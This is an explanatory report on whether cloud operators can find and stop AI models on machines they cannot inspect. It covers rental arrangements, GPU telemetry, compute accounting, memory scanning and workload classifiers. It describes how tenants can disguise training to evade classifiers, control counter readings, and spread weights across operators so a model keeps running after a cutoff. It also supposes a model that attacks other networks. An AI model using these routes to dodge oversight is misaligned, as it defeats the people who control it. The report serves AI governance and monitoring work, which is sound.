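# Can cloud and data-center operators stop AI models they cannot inspect?

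## Who runs the machines, and what does stopping a model involve?

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. Running one takes specialized chips in a data center. The company that trained the model often rents both the chips and the building, commonly from a cloud provider, a company that sells metered access to its computers over a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this reliance on renting to the high upfront cost of data centers and the savings that come with scale.

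The company that owns or runs the infrastructure is the operator. A customer who rents it and runs its own software there is a tenant, and any computing job a tenant runs is a workload. The company that trained the model is the developer, which may or may not be the tenant. A stop is an interruption of a workload against the tenant's wishes or without its help. Heim and colleagues propose that operators help enforce AI rules, because they stand between AI companies and regulators and can refuse access to their machines. One of their examples is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. Stopping a workload is more complicated than it sounds because several companies can interrupt it, each by different means.

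### From the chip to the user

OpenAI, which develops the models behind ChatGPT, does part of its computing in Abilene, Texas, on a campus that the data-center company Crusoe developed with Oracle. Oracle, the cloud provider, began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*, and early training and inference followed. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers, names Oracle as the owner of the hardware and OpenAI as its user. So Nvidia makes the chips, Crusoe has the building, Oracle has the machines, and OpenAI is both the model developer and the tenant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* records the same split between Oracle and OpenAI at a site still under construction.

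Resellers add more companies between the operator of the machines and the people who use a model. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a policy brief on trust in cloud computing, describes a deal in which Google supplies OpenAI using the machines of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, so CoreWeave's customer is Google rather than OpenAI. Nvidia also sells a cloud service that runs on other providers' infrastructure. A business can buy access to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud and build it into a product whose users never deal with OpenAI.

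Large developers also run several such chains side by side. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's own software assigns workloads to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, or graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that would help them compete. A tenant in that position has an ordinary commercial reason to want the operator to see as little as possible.

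This dependence is also long-term. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Even Anthropic Direct, its plan for data centers of its own, relies on partners to secure the sites and manage the facilities.

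### Four ways to rent

What an operator can see and do depends on what it has rented out. It also depends on who controls the operating system, the software that starts programs and manages a machine's memory and storage, and who holds the encryption keys that make stored data readable.

In colocation, the tenant rents space, power and cooling, and installs machines that it owns or rents from someone else. Leases of entire buildings work similarly. *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B* (Chen, 2026) describes one for a campus in Kentucky. A landlord who supplies only the building controls the doors and the electricity but cannot log in to the machines, because whoever installs them controls the operating system and holds the access keys.

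With bare metal, the tenant rents a whole physical machine that belongs to the operator. The tenant picks the operating system and can keep the keys to itself. It can also bring its own hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines, or do without one, as the software vendor Virtana's *What is AWS Nitro?* explains for Amazon's bare-metal service. The operator keeps physical possession of the machine, controls its network connection and can take the machine back.

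With virtual machines, each tenant gets a slice of a computer that behaves like a whole one. The tenant runs the operating system inside its virtual machine, and the operator runs the hypervisor, the layer underneath. The tenant can hold the encryption keys itself or leave them in a key-storage service that the operator provides. If it uses the operator's service, the secrecy of the stored data depends partly on how that service restricts the operator's own staff.

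In a managed service, the operator runs the model, and customers send it prompts and receive answers. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from several developers this way, including Anthropic. The operator controls the operating system, usually manages the keys to the stored model, and knows which model it is serving. It can withdraw that model and leave the rest of its catalog running. The difficulty of stopping a model the operator cannot inspect arises mostly in the other three arrangements, where the operator rents out machines and the tenant supplies the model.

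### Isolation and encryption

Virtual machines belonging to rival companies can share one physical computer. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own portion of memory and processing time and prevents it from accessing the others' portions. According to Heim and colleagues, the operator is usually responsible for this isolation, the premises and the network, while the tenant is responsible for its own data, staff and access rules.

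A second barrier separates the tenant from the operator. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, says its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its virtual machines, provides both barriers. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to the host computers or read a virtual machine's memory. Employees doing maintenance can use only a limited set of administrative commands, which the system authenticates and logs, and none of them gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the restriction also covers anything customers send to GPUs and other AI chips, and AWS lists model weights among the things an infrastructure operator must be unable to access. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that a tenant can also lock out its own employees. More recently, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* described the formal verification of the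 hypervisor, which means using mathematical proof to check that code does what its specification requires.

This is AWS's account of its own product. But a provider that uses its lack of access to customers' machines as a selling point cannot reasonably inspect the machine of a tenant it suspects. If the design works as AWS describes, the provider would also be technically unable to do so.

Data can be encrypted in storage, in transit and in use. Encryption in storage (also "at rest") scrambles what is on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk cannot read the data without the key. Encryption in transit scrambles data while it moves across a network. Neither protects data during computation, because an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted numbers. While a model is running, its weights and its users' prompts are therefore readable in memory, and software with enough control over the machine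 could copy them. Encryption in use is meant to prevent this. It is part of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep code and data encrypted or sealed off from the operator during processing, inside an area of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). AWS also applies the term "confidential computing" to Nitro's access restrictions, and calls the protection "always on".

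A tenant who says its model is "encrypted" may mean any of these. Encrypted storage alone does not stop an operator with access to the running machine from identifying the model.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. The two use the machines differently, so an operator trying to stop a model has different targets in each case.

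Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on one job and exchange results constantly. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, with the technology of the time, those chips had to be physically together. Inference consists of many separate requests and can run on more loosely connected chips. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that the mix of chip generations at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, was poorly suited to training but workable for Anthropic, which needed capacity for inference. Anthropic took the entire site, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

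A large training run is a single conspicuous job, usually under one tenant. An inference service runs many copies of the same weights, possibly on several operators' machines, and each copy may be serving thousands of unrelated users.

### The four tasks of a stop

Suppose an operator hears that a model somewhere on its machines is breaking into other companies' computers. The operator has to find the right workload, decide to stop it, interrupt it, and keep it stopped.

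Interrupting a workload is the task operators are best equipped to do. Cloud systems commonly separate a data plane, the servers that run customers' work, from a control plane, the services that create, change and delete customers' resources. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes this design for the company's own virtual machines. An operator can delete a machine through the control plane without knowing what is in its memory. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because encrypted work also stops when the computer loses power. Heim and colleagues rate revoking a customer's access as "highly feasible" and note that operators already do it widely. They also mention milder measures, such as reducing the computing power available to a customer.

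Finding the right workload is harder. The same paper concludes that operators could probably recognize large-scale training and large-scale inference from telemetry, the measurements that infrastructure produces about itself, such as power draw and network volume. But it describes withdrawing service from one particular model as "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though further technical work might change that. This was expert judgment in 2024 and was not tested by experiment. If a tenant serves the same model on ten thousand machines, and one of the tenant's customers is using it for an attack, the operator sees only ten thousand busy machines under one account. It can close the whole account, or it can switch off machines one at a time without knowing which of them carries the attack, or whether the tenant's software will pass the attacker's next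 request to another machine. The tenant could trace the request through its own logs, but an operator acting without the tenant's help would not have them.

The further down the chain an operator is, the more it also has to shut down to stop a model. A managed-service provider can remove the model itself. A cloud provider can shut off a virtual machine or an account, and a landlord who controls only a circuit breaker can cut power to the building.

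The decision to stop a model is harder when an operator cannot target only the harmful activity, because it must justify everything it shuts down. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is an example. After the companies announced the lease, Elon Musk posted that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The blogger Simon Willison, who reproduced the posts, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release had no such clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that its presence in the contract was unconfirmed. In his post, Musk did not say how SpaceX would detect or judge the harm. He described taking back the computing power and did not mention stopping only the part that caused the damage.

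The published exit terms let Anthropic or SpaceX end their business relationship, but they are far too slow to stop a model that is carrying out an attack. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, allowed either side to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found in Anthropic's October filing that neither side can now give notice before January 2027.

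Operators also have a financial reason to hesitate before cutting off a large tenant, because they would lose the revenue. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX gets more than half its revenue from renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX also trains its own models, so cutting off a tenant may hurt a competitor, and outsiders would have reason to doubt SpaceX's motives even when it was right.

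Stopping a model also requires keeping it off, and deleting a virtual machine does not remove copies of the weights that the tenant keeps elsewhere. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could spread their work over several operators to escape oversight, and want common reporting standards for that reason. A model can also stay online without any attempt at evasion if the tenant already rents from four operators and uses software to assign work among them. If one operator cuts the tenant off, the model keeps running on the other three operators' machines, over which the first has no authority.

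## What can an operator see without opening a customer's workload?

Cloud and data-center operators keep records for billing customers, tracking which machines each customer rented and for how long, and predicting machine failures. They can consult these records without reading a customer's code, and they could collect more information with equipment they already own. Other information is unavailable to them because they have promised not to look at it, they designed their systems to keep it hidden from them, or the customer controls the machine.

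The table sorts the main kinds of information by rental arrangement. "Collects" means operators ordinarily have the information already. "Could collect" means the equipment allows collection, though practice varies between companies. "No" means a contract, the system's design or the tenant's control of the machine prevents it.

| Information | Colocation | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed model service |
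|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and payment | Collects | Collects | Collects | Collects, for the account holder only |
| Number and type of chips | Could estimate from power or a site visit | Collects | Collects | Collects |
| Hours used | Knows the lease term and when the power is on | Collects | Collects | Collects |
| Power and heat | Collects, by room or rack | Collects for the machine; could collect for each GPU | Collects for the machine; could collect for each GPU | Collects, but many customers may share a machine |
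| Network volume and destinations | Could collect, if it supplies the connection | Collects volume; could collect destinations | Collects volume; could collect destinations | Collects |
| Chip counters | No | No, without the tenant's help | Could collect on a shared GPU; no on a GPU handed over whole | Could collect |
| Memory contents | No | No | Depends on the hypervisor; contracts usually require permission | Could read, unless the design prevents it |
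| Prompts and outputs | No | No | No, without reading memory | Could read or filter, unless it has agreed not to |

In an emergency, network records can help an operator trace an attack. Encryption in transit hides the contents of traffic but not the addresses used to deliver it. If a company under attack reports the address the attack comes from, the operator can look up which tenant was using it. This leads to the machine that sent the attack traffic, which may not be the one running the model. An AI agent's commands can run on an ordinary server that calls the model over the network, and the model may be in another operator's data center.

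### The case for using operators' records

The argument that such records could serve public oversight comes largely from Heim and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed four roles for operators. A securer protects model weights and data from theft. A record keeper retains general information about who used how much computing power. A verifier checks customers' claims, such as what kind of job they are running. An enforcer restricts or withdraws service when a customer breaks the rules.

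Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and banks keep customer records and ask about suspicious transactions. The argument is that operators would be well placed to do the same because few can host the most advanced models and each typically serves several AI companies. A regulator could also ignore nearly all of the operators' customers, since hardly anyone rents tens of thousands of AI chips.

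Heim and colleagues separated record keeping from reporting to the government. The operator would hold most of the information itself and hand it over when it found a violation or received a legal demand. Regulators might require advance notice only in special cases, such as a very large training run. The proposal is therefore less intrusive than it may sound, but a record may go unused until someone has a reason to ask for it.

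The roles are not equally easy to fill. The paper's rating for record keeping was "highly feasible". Ordinary security measures, combined with sensible precautions by the customer, were probably enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not well-funded experts such as state-backed hackers. Verification was more complicated, and most of the paper's technical analysis concerns it. An operator might want to verify:

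- who the customer is;
- what type of workload is running, such as large-scale training or inference, which the paper calls workload classification;
- how much computing the workload has consumed, which it calls compute accounting;
- the details, such as which model is running or what data went into training it.

The central claim is that operators could tell what type of workload a customer is running and how much computing it uses from data they mostly already have. Learning the details would require access to the customer's code and data, unless confidential computing eventually lets customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

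Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. Providers knew customers' names, bank details, tax identifiers and the network addresses from which they logged in, though a determined customer can falsify much of that information. The number of chips a customer rented and the hours it had them are hard to falsify because the operator generates those records itself. Providers also measured power draw and the traffic between machines, mainly to maintain the equipment, and some also recorded how busy the chips and their memory were. None of this included customers' code or training data, which, by design, providers generally cannot inspect or retain.

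A large training run should be recognizable in this telemetry. Its chips would constantly exchange data with each other, stay busy at a fairly steady rate, and send or receive little internet traffic, whereas the load from inference typically rises and falls. An operator could therefore ask a large customer what it planned to do, compare the answer with the telemetry, and follow up if the two didn't match.

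The interviews are better evidence of what operators collect than of what they could infer from it. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research that uses workload data to run their data centers more efficiently, so this kind of analysis is familiar to them. But Heim and colleagues did not try to classify a frontier training run, and they warned that results from research machines might not carry over to commercial ones. They also noted that the arrangement is weakest where the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners, because both would gain from a false report. For those cases they suggested outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

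### Who can read the counters on a GPU

A GPU contains performance counters, circuits that count events such as executed instructions. They provide much more detail about a workload than a bill does. Heim and colleagues thought that operators could collect such measurements with existing tools, but that doing so would be difficult on bare metal, where the tenant runs all the software. The chip maker's documentation indicates that it would also be difficult on many virtual machines.

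An operator can give a virtual machine a GPU in two ways. It can keep the chip under the hypervisor's control and divide it into virtual GPUs for several virtual machines, or it can hand the entire chip to one virtual machine, which is called pass-through. With pass-through, the tenant's operating system runs the driver, the program that controls the GPU.

According to Nvidia's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, when a GPU is divided into virtual GPUs, an administrator working from the hypervisor can see how much of the chip's computing capacity and memory bandwidth each one is using, updated every second. The tool that reports these figures can also break them down by application and name each application.

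With pass-through, the administrator loses this view. The tool does not list the chip when run from the hypervisor, and only software inside the tenant's virtual machine can monitor the chip's performance. Nvidia's *Using GPU Pass-Through* repeats the restriction. This restriction affects the customers of most interest here, because large AI workloads need whole GPUs and usually run on machines reserved for a single tenant.

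This documentation covers Nvidia's own virtualization software. Large cloud providers write or adapt their own hypervisors, and one of them might have found another way to reach the counters. But the provider would have to build that access deliberately, and AWS advertises that its staff have no access to what customers send to their GPUs.

Nvidia also makes Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors large fleets of GPUs through an agent, a small program that runs on each machine. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers, including the machine's network addresses and operating system, the serial number of each GPU, the amount of GPU memory in use, clock speeds and memory errors. The memory figure would help an operator guess the size of a model. But Nvidia describes the service as opt-in and "customer-installed", and on a rented machine the tenant decides which programs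 the operating system runs. An operator could make the agent a condition of the lease, but would then depend on a program running on a machine that the tenant controls.

An operator can usually read GPU power use without going through the server's operating system. Most servers have a baseboard management controller on the main board, a small separate computer that administrators use to check and restart the machine. According to Nvidia's *Redfish API*, which documents the interface to these controllers on Nvidia's DGX servers, the controller in an H100 system reports the average power of each of its eight GPUs. Newer B200 and GB200 systems also report each chip's temperature and the total energy it has used. An Nvidia manual for the GB200 also lists the volume of data that passes over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and through the ports of the network switches.

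So an operator that cannot read the counters may still be able to watch every GPU's electricity use and much of the traffic between GPUs. This supports what Heim and colleagues wrote about measurements taken from outside the machine, at least for this type of hardware. Each cloud company decides whether to store the readings and for how long. The readings are also less exact than counters. A chip draws more power when it works harder, but not in strict proportion, so an operator needs to calibrate the readings for each type of chip before converting watts into computation.

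### How much computing a tenant could have done

For some questions the operator needs no telemetry at all. If it knows how many chips a tenant had and for how long, it can calculate the most computing the tenant could possibly have done:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication or addition. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI training. A tenant that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, can therefore perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations.

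No real workload reaches that ceiling, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the ceiling that a workload achieves is its utilization. At 40% utilization, the tenant would have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The operator can rule out such a run on these machines from the bill alone, if the tenant used 16-bit numbers. Even at full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform that many operations, and at 40% utilization they would need about 292. The operator can make this check without the tenant's cooperation and without seeing anything the tenant might consider secret.

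The proof fails if the tenant trains with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast, and the threshold counts operations regardless of number size, so the ceiling rises to about 1.5 × 10^26. To pass the threshold in 90 days, the tenant would have to sustain roughly 65% utilization. At 40%, it would reach only 6.2 × 10^25. An operator might reasonably doubt that the tenant passed 10^26, but it would now be relying on an assumption about how efficient the tenant's engineers are instead of a physical limit.

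Billing records don't show which number format a tenant used. Hardware counters might help, since Nvidia GPUs from the H100's generation onward can report what share of their arithmetic uses each of several formats. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories for the units that do most AI arithmetic as integer, double precision, half precision (16-bit) and "any". None is specific to 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format an operator would most need to identify. With pass-through, only the tenant can read these counters.

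The peak rate an operator assumes for each chip affects which customers it decides to watch. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the 16-bit peak used above, the same assumptions give about 38,000 H100s. An operator that looked only at tenants with 60,000 chips or more could therefore miss a run that crossed the threshold on about 38,000.

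A colocation landlord has no list of the chips in its building, but it has an electricity meter. Nvidia's documentation lists a maximum power setting of 700 watts for the H100, so 10,000 of them could draw 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. If the landlord knows which chips are in the building, it can use the meter to estimate roughly how many there are. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the 7 megawatts is going to 10,000 H100s, a smaller number of faster chips, or machines unrelated to AI.

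An operator can more easily use the calculation to rule out a forbidden training run than to show that one took place, because a tenant with enough chips for such a run may have used them for a hundred small experiments or to serve a chatbot. Heim and colleagues therefore intended compute accounting to work alongside workload classification, which would divide the total among different kinds of work. The ceiling also covers only one operator's machines, and a tenant may do only part of a longer training run on them. For this reason, they recommended tracking the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the running total. Records of traffic leaving the data center could indicate whether machines elsewhere were taking part.

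Compute accounting is much less useful for stopping a finished model than for detecting a large training run. A training run above 10^26 operations uses an enormous amount of compute, but a model that is breaking into someone's network may be running on a handful of GPUs, in which case the operator's records would show only a small, paying customer.

### Scanning a virtual machine's memory

Some operators look inside their customers' machines, with permission. In February 2022, Google opened a public preview of a service that searches virtual machines for cryptocurrency-mining software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud protects VMs against cryptojacking with agentless threat detection service* (2022). Usually an intruder has broken into a customer's account and is mining at the customer's expense. Google had found mining on 86% of the compromised cloud machines in one of its security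 reports, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*.

The service is part of the hypervisor and reads a virtual machine's memory from outside while the machine keeps running, so the customer installs nothing and malware inside the machine has difficulty interfering with the scanner. Google Cloud says that the service scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It examines the names of the running applications, how much processor time each one uses, the processor's performance counters and the machine code being executed. It also computes hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, from the contents of memory and compares them with those of known mining programs. In addition, it searches for patterns that mining software is known to use, such as particular constants in its calculations.

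Google inspects customers' memory automatically and on a large scale, which AWS says its own system makes impossible. They differ because each company made its own choices about how to design its hypervisor and what to promise. According to Heim and colleagues, providers' terms generally bar them from accessing customer data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep their systems working or the law requires it. Google's customers give permission by using the service.

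That arrangement suits a customer who is the victim. Google Cloud sends the findings to the customer's own security dashboard. It turns the scans on automatically for organizations that subscribe to the premium tier of its security product, but those organizations can turn them off, and a tenant under suspicion probably would. Google would need different contracts, and probably a legal basis for them, to scan a tenant against its wishes.

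The service has technical limits too. It cannot scan virtual machines that use confidential computing, because their memory is encrypted. It does not support machines with Arm processors, and it has limited coverage of Windows mining programs. The service also scans copies of customers' disks for malware, but not disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages.

For AI, the larger gap is probably the GPU. Google's description of the memory scans covers only the main processor and its memory, but a model running on a GPU normally keeps its weights in the GPU's own memory. Scanning the main memory might still reveal that a tenant is running common AI software, since the program names would be there, but the operator learns little from that when the tenant rented the machine for its GPUs.

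To identify a particular model, an operator would also need something to compare it with. Mining programs circulate widely, so Google can collect samples and compute their fingerprints in advance. An operator could do the same for a model with published weights. For a private model, it would need the developer to supply a copy or a fingerprint, and even then a tenant that had trained the model further would have different weights.

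### When the operator runs the model

In a managed model service, prompts and answers pass through software that the operator runs, and that software has to decrypt the prompts before the model can process them. The operator can therefore log both prompts and answers, check them with an automated filter, refuse a request, or trace a series of suspicious requests to one account. This abuse monitoring requires neither chip counters nor power readings. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their analysis but noted that the same four roles could apply if governments wanted to regulate these services.

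The operator is limited here mostly by its agreement with the customer. A hospital or a bank may refuse to use a service that keeps copies of its prompts, and the operator may accept that condition to win the contract. The wording determines what the operator can still check. An operator that promises to delete prompts once the model has answered, or that no employee will read them, can still run a filter over them as they pass through. If it agrees to switch the filter off, it gives up its best means of noticing abuse. It would still know which model it was serving, to which account and how much that account used it, and it could cut the account off after a complaint from outside.

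Even an operator with full access to the prompts can't always identify the person responsible. A company that builds a product on a managed model sends its users' requests through its own account. The operator can read and refuse a request for help with a break-in, but it may have to ask the company which user sent it.

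## How accurately can AI workloads be identified from outside?

When a tenant supplies its own model, the operator has no prompts to read and must rely on telemetry. Heim and colleagues did not test their idea that telemetry would reveal a workload's type, but researchers have since tried it on real GPUs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work, using measurements that Nvidia's chips already make. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy using a probe around a GPU's power cable. Both studies used far fewer chips than a frontier developer rents, and if an operator were looking for a rare workload, the same error rates would make a much larger share of its alerts false.

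### How a classifier works

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories after learning from examples that people have already sorted. For GPU workloads, the process has five steps:

1. Monitoring software samples the telemetry, for instance by recording the GPU's power draw once a second.
2. The software cuts the readings into windows of, say, 30 seconds and computes features, which are numbers that summarize each window. One feature might be the average power. Another might be how closely each reading resembles the one from five seconds earlier, which reveals a regular rhythm.
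3. A learning program compares these features with those of labeled examples, recorded while researchers ran workloads of a known type.
4. For each new window, the classifier outputs a probability that the GPU was training a model.
5. The operator applies a threshold. If it flags every window with a probability above 0.5, it will catch more training than with a threshold of 0.9, but it will also raise more false alarms.

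Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees into one probability. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power varies by more than a set amount. For practical use, they recommend a version with two forests, one to separate AI from other computing and a second to separate training from inference. The second forest uses patterns over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory use, which depend heavily on the chip and the model.

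Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier sorts correctly. Three other measures distinguish between kinds of error:

recall = training windows flagged ÷ all training windows

false positive rate = other windows flagged ÷ all other windows

precision = training windows flagged ÷ all windows flagged

Recall is measured only on training jobs, and the false positive rate only on other jobs. Precision depends on both rates and on how common training is among the jobs the operator checks.

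### Why training and inference leave different traces

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During inference, the GPU runs the tokens through the model's weights to produce an output, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes.

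For a model with N weights, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N. Inference uses only the forward pass and training uses both, so a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token for inference and 420 billion for training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, and that nobody can train the model without using this extra energy.

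An operator can't check that ratio directly, because it doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed. A GPU that serves many users at once can be just as busy as one that is training. Power use may differ at scale. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues, who found that inference drew less power than training in Microsoft's data centers. But a busy inference service and an inefficient training run could still draw the same power.

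Other single measurements have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of AI work other than training on an H100 and examined their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. In 101 of them, or about 35%, the intensity was within the range typical of training. They concluded that a classifier has to use changes in the readings over time.

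The optimizer update is especially helpful for distinguishing training from inference, which has no equivalent step. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the update's speed to depend mainly on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units with less to do. In their recordings, power use became quieter during the update and picked up again with the next forward pass. Training repeats this cycle many times.

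### Tests on nine GPU models

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Tajdari at the University of Virginia. They read nine counters once a second through Nvidia's management software. The counters show how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the rest of the computer. The counters contain no code, weights or prompts, and reading them does not measurably slow the workload.

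The researchers carried out 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, for models from small image-recognition networks to language models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 were inference runs, including chat, speech recognition and image generation. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

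The classifier used 166 features computed from each window of readings. With 30-second windows, its accuracy was 98.21% and its false positive rate was 3.06%. Its recall was 98.90%, meaning it missed about one training window in 90. Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy, so an operator would not need to wait long for a first answer.

These figures are for new runs of programs that may also have appeared in the training data, because the researchers split the data by run rather than by program. In a harder test on undisguised workloads, they withheld one workload at a time from training and then used the classifier to label it, with an average accuracy of 97.6%. This test is closer to an operator's situation, because tenants write their own software and change it often.

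The researchers also tested the classifier on GPU models it had not been trained on. When trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was right every time for eight of the nine and more than 99% of the time for the B200. It was much less accurate when trained on only one model. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both the training and test chips were data-center GPUs, but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer chip and tested on data-center chips. An operator therefore needs training examples from several kinds of data-center GPU, which a large cloud provider could easily record.

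Rahman and Tajdari also disguised some of the training, and a classifier not trained on that disguise identified 43–87% of the hardest cases.

The researchers also checked the GPU's power counter against an outside meter by plugging a desktop computer into a smart plug and comparing the two readings. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt on the counter corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall, with a typical error of 38 watts. The counter thus seems reliable when nobody interferes with it. In a data center, however, one cable may feed many GPUs, so an outside meter would show their combined power.

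### Who controls the counters

These results depend on the tenant not tampering with the counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. That is true of a service where the operator runs the operating system and the tenant submits jobs, but not of bare metal or pass-through. Large AI tenants usually choose one of those two arrangements, and in both only the tenant can read the counters.

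For such tenants, the operator would classify numbers that the tenant reports about itself, so a better classifier would not solve the problem. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need counters that the monitored party cannot alter, signed telemetry, and protection for the monitoring software itself. They present their work as moving the question from machine learning to hardware security.

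Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current instead of using the counters. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models with published weights, each during inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, whereas labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

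The tenant's software can change this probe's readings only by changing how the workload runs. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, a classifier that had not seen the disguise being tested detected at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases and 48–88% in the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%.

The method suits an operator better than a regulator, because the operator has the server in its own building. An operator that rents out bare metal or virtual machines could fit the probe without asking for access to the tenant's software. A colocation provider would need permission to open machines it doesn't own. Cheaper equipment might be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data to 38,000 readings a second.

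But the tests used one physical GPU and models of 4 to 21 billion weights. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation of an answer, and each workload ran in a continuous loop. A chatbot with real users generates long answers and has quiet periods, so the 97% may not apply to it.

Many operators already have a third source of data, the power readings from their servers' baseboard management controllers. These readings are much less frequent than the probe's and cover fewer quantities than the nine counters. Neither team tested a classifier on these readings alone, so it is unclear how much an operator could learn from them about a workload's type.

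*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted. Its method is to send the GPU a calculation and time the answer, which should take longer if the chip is busy with something else. Different calculations load different parts of the chip: one requires many parallel guesses, one has to run in sequence, one multiplies large matrices, and one tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

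The answers indicate how busy the chip is, while a classifier tries to determine what kind of work it is doing. A fully occupied chip might be training a model, serving one or simulating the weather. The researchers describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators", not proof. The tenant would also have to let the calculations run, and some of them use considerable power. The technique might help an operator check a claim that rented chips are idle.

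### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, all in one machine. The Colossus 1 data center has more than 220,000. In a cluster like that, chips exchange data over a network between servers as well as over the short connections inside each server.

Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain recognizable because the chips must communicate so much. Their results are consistent with this: the classifier identified at least 99.6% of training across several GPUs, even when they disguised it. It seems reasonable to expect that a run on 50,000 chips would be conspicuous, but none of these studies recorded one. That expectation also gives little indication of how often other workloads would be mistaken for training.

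False positives depend on how closely other jobs resemble training. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is how chatbots run and probably how much rented AI hardware is used. If such services sometimes resemble training, the false positive rate in a real data center will be higher than 3.06%. The researchers also tested only Nvidia GPUs, so an operator would need different counters and new examples for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs.

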